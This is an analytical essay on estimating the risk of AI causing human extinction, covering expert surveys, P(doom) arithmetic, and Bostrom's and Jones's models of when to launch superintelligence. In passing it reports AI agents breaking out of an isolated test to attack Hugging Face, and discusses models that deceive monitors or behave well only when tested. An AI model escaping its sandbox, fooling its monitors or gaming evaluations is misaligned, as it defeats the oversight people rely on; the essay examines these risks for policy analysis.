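The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claims that AI will suddenly leap to superintelligence and that a superintelligence would overpower people. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can withhold power from an AI system by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it down. They also argue that any system that badly misread its instructions would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with dangerous ones.

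The break-ins of 2026 weaken that last argument, because the models involved were very good at ordinary work. The point about slow adoption holds up better, because an advance such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change how a hospital is run.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, also thinks that the fifth step confuses intelligence with power. In The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, he says that an AI trying to turn the planet into paperclips would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and public anger. He also doubts that an engineered virus could kill everyone, since the deadliest viruses tend to spread less well. Planning rules, lawsuits and public anger are real obstacles for an AI that acts openly, but one that hid its plans might avoid them. Someone designing a virus might also get round the natural trade-off between deadliness and spread. Walsh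 thinks the likeliest disaster is a slow one in which job losses, misinformation and artificial companions wear society down.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes the second step, arguing that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer has since pointed to an Anthropic experiment that suggests otherwise. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The models evidently leaned against punishment, but they may have learned this from human writing, and it is much less than a lasting goal of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show less than the reviewer supposes, because by "wanting" they mean only what the chess program Stockfish does when it keeps trying to win.

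Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts the third, fifth and sixth steps without declaring any of them false. AI companies have thousands of engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes, whereas evolution had none. Humanity might also have other AI systems on its side in a conflict. On trial and error, Kraus sees no reason to expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Without one, each generation of AI could help researchers align the next.

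Kraus also criticises the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government regulates it. Events have partly supported this criticism. By early December 2026, two weeks after Claude proved the hypothesis, legislators in two countries had introduced bans and Anthropic had announced a halt to its most advanced work. But Anthropic's tests had given no warning of that year's break-ins.

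Someone who rejects the whole chain may still have reason to worry. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control. Even a perfectly obedient system could help a person cause the catastrophe if it made terrible weapons easy to build.

### What the surveys asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

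Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated any one risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers did not list these efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

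Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With mitigations, they lowered both estimates to about 12%, and the estimate for misalignment from about 17% to 9%. No estimate was below 5% in either scenario.

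These figures are alarming, but they include catastrophes far short of extinction. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without killing anyone, and $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of America's annual output. The researchers did not ask for the chance of extinction, or for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. Adding up the answers would not give the latter, because the risks overlap. For instance, an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both of the top two risks.

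People who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their panelists were risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

Earlier surveys did ask about extinction, but before most of the events that now shape the debate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events such as elections, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a later survey of researchers, published in December 2024, that counted extreme disempowerment as well as extinction. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

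Harford describes a newer project in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI causing disasters of various sizes. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The project also covers disasters that kill as few as a thousand people, which may happen often enough to show whether the forecasts are accurate.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
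|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years, in one statement | 10–20% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without aggressive government action | Not stated | Above 90% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Below 5% |
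| Saeri and colleagues' panel | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | By September 2030 | 21.5% |

Few of these rows are estimates of the same thing, and they also rest on different assumptions about what governments will do. MIRI's figure is for a world without strong new policies, while a forecaster who gives 1% may be expecting regulation to prevent a catastrophe. One of Hanania's readers points out that such a forecast is not an argument against regulation.

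### Multiplying the steps

Breaking an estimate into parts can make it less arbitrary. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, humanity might ban it, its goals might make it harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

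The inputs in this table are invented, but both columns resemble views that informed people hold.

| Protection that fails | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 50% | 95% |
| A ban | 70% | 95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 80% |
| Detection and shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| **All four** | **0.35%** | **65%** |

The optimist's total is close to the superforecasters' median, and the pessimist's is about 186 times higher, even though neither made an absurd assumption at any step.

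The optimist may also have made a mistake if the 10% for detection is the failure rate across all systems, aligned or not. Misaligned systems could be much harder to catch, because a model that deceives its trainers may deceive its monitors too. If detection fails for 60% of misaligned systems, the total rises sixfold to 2.1%, even if the failure rate across all systems is still 10%.

A connection between steps can also lower the total. Misaligned systems may cause smaller accidents first, and frightened governments may respond with a ban. If this halved the chance of a ban failing when alignment fails, the total would drop from 2.1% to about 1%.

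Averaging before multiplying causes another error. Someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right should average their totals, which gives 33%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives only 13%, because it ignores that a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. Experts do seem to divide this way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research that found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

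The list of steps may be incomplete. Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, notes that humanity might survive because many powerful AI systems held one another in check, even if most were misaligned. Overlooking such a possibility leads people to overestimate the danger, while those who instead list the routes to disaster will underestimate it if they miss one. He suggests treating the first method's estimate as an upper limit and the second's as a lower limit. This is sensible, although bad inputs would make both limits unreliable.

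### Whether P(doom) means anything

Two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse argued in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that the debate relies on seemingly precise figures for poorly specified disasters. They want analysts to examine how such disasters could actually happen. To show how badly that analysis can go, they cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't make more warheads.

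The question is fair, but answering it would identify another route to extinction, not rule one out. The argument that extinction is the wrong standard is stronger, since a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. The same argument counts against relying on a superintelligence ban alone, which would not stop people from misusing existing AI.

They also call misalignment incoherent, because critics use the word both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that disobeys its instructions. This objection applies only when the word is used loosely. A model that helps a terrorist against its developer's wishes has failed its developer, and one that hacks a website to finish a task has failed both its developer and its user.

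Some researchers have begun to specify how things could go wrong without estimating the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of an AI catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers. It also allows for a gradual, permanent loss of control with no catastrophe, which an analyst who looks only for wars and plagues would miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In October 2026 they republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI, and there is no theory from which to calculate its probability. Physicists did have a theory to work from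 in 1942, when they feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*.

That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show that her judgement is reliable on this one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. So nobody could tell from her record whether her 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

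Decimal places make the problem worse. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives an estimate that started at about 37.5%, the product of eleven steps. The author thought that was too high and adjusted it to 3.38%, but a year later the figure was 17.42%.

Defenders of estimates reply that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts on one. Suppose a ban would cause 83 million deaths by delaying cures, but remove a risk that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive. If only those lives count, the ban is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%. A minister who accepts this reasoning but rejects the ban is implicitly treating the risk as lower than that. If the ban would remove only half the risk, the threshold rises to 2%.

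Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Someone who agrees that restrictions would increase the danger can oppose a ban at any P(doom). But a minister who thinks a ban would work still has to estimate P(doom), because a ban's drawbacks are justified only if the danger is large enough.

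The minister only needs to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below her threshold. In the worked example, the optimist's estimate of 0.35% is below the 1% threshold, but allowing for misaligned systems that can fool their monitors raises it to 2.1%. She would learn more from testing whether monitors can catch a deceptive model than from asking another expert for a P(doom).

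## Weighing longer lives against the chance that everyone dies

The minister's 1% threshold came from assuming that a ban would lead to 83 million deaths. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a permanent ban could deprive nearly everyone alive of centuries of extra life. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make the danger of AI a serious subject. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that everyone now living will die too unless medicine changes radically. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say the same will happen if nobody builds it.

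Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The patient may die on the operating table, but without surgery his small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. A successful operation would give him many more years in better health. He can also delay in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but he may die first.

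The comparison makes the decision look more urgent than it is for most people. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years, in which surgeons could improve a great deal. Bostrom's models account for this by using the 40-year figure. A surgeon also knows how earlier patients fared, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence before. The models can't remove that uncertainty, so Bostrom tries a wide range of risks.

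### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

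Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, and so counted double, the limit would rise to 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60 years.

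Even 33% is higher than most expert estimates of the chance of extinction. But a simple average of years can justify very strange bets. Suppose success had only one chance in 100 of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left life expectancy at 40. The average would be 53.6 years, which would still justify accepting up to a 25% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom doesn't propose that anyone act on the 97% figure, and his later models add much that this one leaves out.

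### How long to wait

Most people who want a pause expect safety researchers to use it. Bostrom's second model therefore lets the risk fall over time. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk is *p*₀ for a launch today and *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years of safety research, where *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then e^(−*r*) = 0.9 and *r* is about 0.105.

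If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success brings. A longer wait improves the chance of success but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. Setting the derivative of E(*t*) to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

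*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The time it takes to bring the risk down to that level is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best time to launch is now.

With safety progress of 10% a year, the wait is about eight months if the starting risk is 20% and 9.4 years if it is 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, because *p*\* doesn't depend on the starting risk. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the delay would also lower the share of people who survive by about two points.

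An 18.6% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive amounts to 1.5 billion expected deaths, though the actual number would be either zero or 8.3 billion. This launch would be slightly more dangerous than a game of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, which carries a 16.7% chance of death and which Bostrom rejects as a comparison. He can answer that refusing to play roulette avoids the danger, but people who refuse superintelligence will still die, though on average 40 years later.

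The next table applies the formula to other rates of safety progress.

| Fall in risk per year | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The formula favours an early launch both when safety research moves quickly, because people don't need to wait long, and when it hardly advances, because waiting gains them little. So the risk at which it favours launching is highest when safety research is going worst. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the formula implies that people facing a 50% chance of extinction should launch today. This is because the model's only options are waiting and launching, but a government could also try to speed up the research.

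### Counting the years differently

So far, a year of life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom then applies a discount of 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. Most of the 1,400 years lose nearly all their value, and the highest acceptable risk of everyone dying in a now-or-never launch drops from 97% to 44%.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours an earlier date. Assuming it is thousands of times better wouldn't change the date much more, because people would still need to survive the launch to enjoy it.

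His last change is to value extra years less the more years someone already expects, so ten more years mean less to someone who expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. This makes people more cautious about gambling with the years they have. The figures in the table below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for the top right entry. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

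| Change to the model | Wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 8 months | 9.4 years | 31 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 93 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 44 years |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 46 years |

The top right entry in Bostrom's table is 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31. The printed figure is probably a mistake, since it matches the neighbouring entry for a starting risk of 80%.

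The last column comes closest to the views of MIRI's research leadership, who put the risk above 90% without aggressive government action. In that column, with discounting alone, the best wait is 93 years, and nine in ten of the people in the model would die before it ended. Someone that pessimistic about both the danger and the research could accept Bostrom's method and still support a halt that outlasts most people now alive.

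Bostrom's allowance for caution may also be too small. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. In his main setting, which he takes from health economics, *x* years are worth *x* to the power of 0.74. Leaving discounting aside, a person with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years. Under his most cautious setting, she would require 116 years, and many people would refuse even that bet.

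### A pause just before release

In these models the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest after developers had built a system that was ready to launch but before they released it widely. Until that system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they could examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about a year, then slower progress as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

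Suppose the risk starts at 20%, then falls at an annual rate of 70% for three months and 25% for the following year, leaving it at about 11%. Over fifteen months before the system existed, with the risk falling at a steady 10% a year, it would have dropped only to 17.5%. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at this late stage lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, developers should speed up beforehand to reach the stage of rapid safety progress sooner.

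He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a system of this power, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use. Another reason he gives for keeping the late pause short is that nearly superintelligent systems could make the world more dangerous in the meantime by helping people build bioweapons or by setting off a war.

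This advice counts against the timing of the American bill's pause, which would start now and stop developers from reaching that stage. But it assumes that the system is harmless until its developers launch it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to be isolated. If a much stronger system could do the same, the months of close study would be dangerous too, and developers would have hurried to reach them.

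In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut it by a fifth. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and hold back after bad ones, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. Yet even in the model the tests are crude, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. A system that recognized tests and behaved well in them would make the results even less informative.

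### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, for later work. Counting future people, or asking whether anyone may impose such a risk on others without their consent, could reverse his conclusion. His models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as a tyranny that AI made impossible to overthrow.

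He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading has some basis, since "swift to harbor" is advice about speed. But Bostrom's case is also an argument for a temporary stop at a critical stage. It is strongest against a permanent ban, which would give up the longer lives even if researchers later made superintelligence safe.

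### Trading survival for wealth

Bostrom's basic model counts only how long people live. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with wealth instead. In its first model, AI makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but each year of using AI also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% figure for illustration.

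Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's yearly consumption (10% divided by 1%). For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six, so society should start using the AI. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying, and society should stop when it reaches ten.

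How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which they call logarithmic utility. On that assumption, society should use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, people would run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survived, become 55 times richer.

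Jones also tries a curve on which well-being has a ceiling, so that unlimited wealth would raise the average American's well-being only from 6 today to 7. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If using the AI brought a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, the limiting ratio would fall to five. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so society should not use the AI at all on either curve.

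Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for three possible rewards. The first column lists the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
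|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.1%. But halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, raises the highest acceptable risk for fast growth from 4.9% to 29%. The difference arises because a rich person gains little from a second car, whereas a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting.

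The difference is large enough to change the decision for people with typical estimates of the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If he also accepted a coefficient of 2, he should reject superintelligence as a way to get rich but might accept it as a way to live to 200.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, since extinction would destroy more of what people value. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

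Jones warns that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should set all of these limits lower.

### Paying to make the launch safer

A government can spend money to reduce the danger, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much it should spend. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output of $85,000 per person.

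His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In today's American economy, that spending would be almost $5 trillion a year.

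Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These estimates don't count future generations. As a rough comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

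Besides launching or waiting, a third option is to speed up safety progress. In Bostrom's basic model, raising that progress from 10% to 50% a year would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to 3.4%, and expected deaths from 1.5 billion to about 280 million. People who started with a 50% risk would also wait less than half as long. The exact percentages depend on guesses, and more funding might not produce such fast progress, but even part of the increase would benefit both the young and the old.

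### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption at a time in Bostrom's basic model, always with safety progress of 10% a year.

| Assumption | Risk at launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 6.0% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Success gives 60 years, not 1,400 | 6.4% | 11 years | 20 years |
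| Ordinary medicine gives 80 years, not 40 | 10.0% | 7 years | 15 years |

The second row corrects the model's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean about 207 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day gives 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. Both rates are consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, because the model has the same share of people die every year, while most real deaths come late in life. The model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths during a short wait as would actually occur. The corrected waits are somewhat too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the correction lengthens the waits more than any of Bostrom's own changes to the model.

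The answer also differs greatly from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting another year barely reduces her life expectancy, so she should want to keep waiting while she is young and safety is still improving. The formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a 48% risk. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier for society as a whole.

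#### Whether success would bring much longer lives

If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk at launch would fall by about two thirds. Raising the gain from 1,400 years to a million would increase the acceptable risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The important question is therefore whether a superintelligence could drastically slow ageing at all.

Nobody has shown that this is possible in people, and AI's mathematical results are only weak evidence for it. But slow clinical trials would not greatly weaken Bostrom's case. If the treatments arrived ten years after launch, the acceptable risk would still be 18.5%, because delaying the launch by a year would also delay the treatments by a year.

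Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that more years add little. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which better medicine might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value life at that age, but it doesn't show how they would feel after living for centuries.

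#### Whether waiting would make the launch safer

The results depend most on the rate of safety progress, which also has the least evidence behind it. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking task, so developers can evidently correct some faults quickly. But that test measured behaviour in one kind of exercise, and no one has measured whether the chance of extinction is falling, or how quickly.

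A ban could speed up or slow down safety progress. It could speed it up by giving researchers more time and stopping companies from building stronger systems before anyone understood the existing ones. But if most progress depends on studying the strongest systems, a ban on building them would slow it down. In the simple model, a ban that cut safety progress from 10% to 1% a year would make launching immediately the better choice for anyone who put the risk below 69%. Supporters of a ban therefore need to explain how safety research would continue under it.

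#### Whether medicine could advance without superintelligence

Bostrom considers a sudden fall in the death rate before superintelligence is launched, to the 1 in 1,400 he assumes for after the launch. With a 3% discount rate, this makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically. With a 1.5% rate, the best pause can become much longer, especially if the risk starts high. He thinks a quick fall is unlikely because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach billions of people. But he says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years.

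His main tables leave this possibility out. If ordinary research made a more modest advance, doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch would fall only slightly, from 97% to 94%. But the risk above which waiting is worthwhile would fall from 18.6% to 10%, because fewer people would die during the wait.

The effect is larger in Jones's model. With a coefficient of 2, he finds a 29% risk acceptable if AI brings fast growth and halves the death rate. If ordinary medicine would have halved it anyway, his formula gives a limit of 4.3%, because people would get the extra century of life without the gamble, which would add only wealth.

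A superintelligence ban would still allow specialized AI for medical research, and a government that imposed the ban could also fund research on ageing. Any progress from this research would reduce what people lose by waiting for superintelligence.

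## Future people, consent and who bears the risk

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counts everyone who might ever live, not only people alive today, and gives nearly the opposite advice. It argues that a civilization that settled other star systems could support happy lives with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space, so every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen.

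### Counting everyone who might ever live

The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support about 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10 trillion fewer people would ever live for each second we delayed settling it. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ per second.

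Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 50-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.000005 percentage points.

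Other dangers limit how long humanity should wait. During a pause, a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end civilization when a well-aligned superintelligence might have prevented it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *r* is the rate of safety progress. This assumes that success would end the other dangers. The table applies the formula with safety progress of 10% a year and compares the results with those of Bostrom's basic model for people alive today.

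| What a year of waiting costs | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% chance | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% chance | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

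Someone who counts future people should therefore usually want a much longer pause than *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends, but not necessarily a permanent ban. If people could settle other galaxies only with a superintelligence's help, never building one would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects. A later Congress could repeal the American ban, but it might never want to. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the people in charge were always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, each new group of leaders might choose to wait a few more decades.

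Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first, so he did not simply change his mind between the two papers. When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its narrow focus, he replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several moral views. Häggström finds this evasive. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half of the analysis now and leave the other half for a future that may never come.

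### Whether future people should outweigh the living

The 62 million people who die each year are negligible next to a population of 10²³ in a settled supercluster, so a government that took the arithmetic literally would let all of them die for a minute reduction in extinction risk. On Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, suspects that he has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe each time he crosses a street.

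It is also unclear who would lose by never being born. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker notes that a couple who conceived at a slightly different moment would have a different child. Almost any policy changes who will exist, so there is no fixed group of future people whose wishes a government could consult. He thinks it more responsible to consider the preferences of people alive now.

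A person can care about humanity's future without relying on an estimate of 10²³ future lives. Suppose a virus made everyone infertile but otherwise let them live long and happy lives. On a strict person-affecting view, this would be bad only because it would upset or inconvenience people already alive. Most people would probably consider it one of the worst things that could happen.

Even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's result. In his basic model with safety progress of 10% a year, launching immediately is best if the risk is no higher than 18.6%. That limit would fall to about 10% for someone who values humanity's survival as much as all the long lives that a successful launch would give to people alive today, and to about 2% for someone who values survival ten times as much.

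The evidence on how much people care about humanity continuing is mixed. A reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited a finding by Schubert and colleagues that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The same reader pointed to falling birth rates, but these are weak evidence, since a couple who want only one child may still want humanity to continue.

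Häggström is sympathetic to concern for future people but now considers it an impractical detour, because he thinks the prospect of AI killing everyone alive by 2030 is reason enough to act. His argument is convincing to someone who, like him, puts the risk at 10% or more. It is less convincing to someone who puts it at 1%, because an early launch is often the better choice at that level in Bostrom's main models. The interests of future people could then decide whether that person favours delay.

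### Who has to agree

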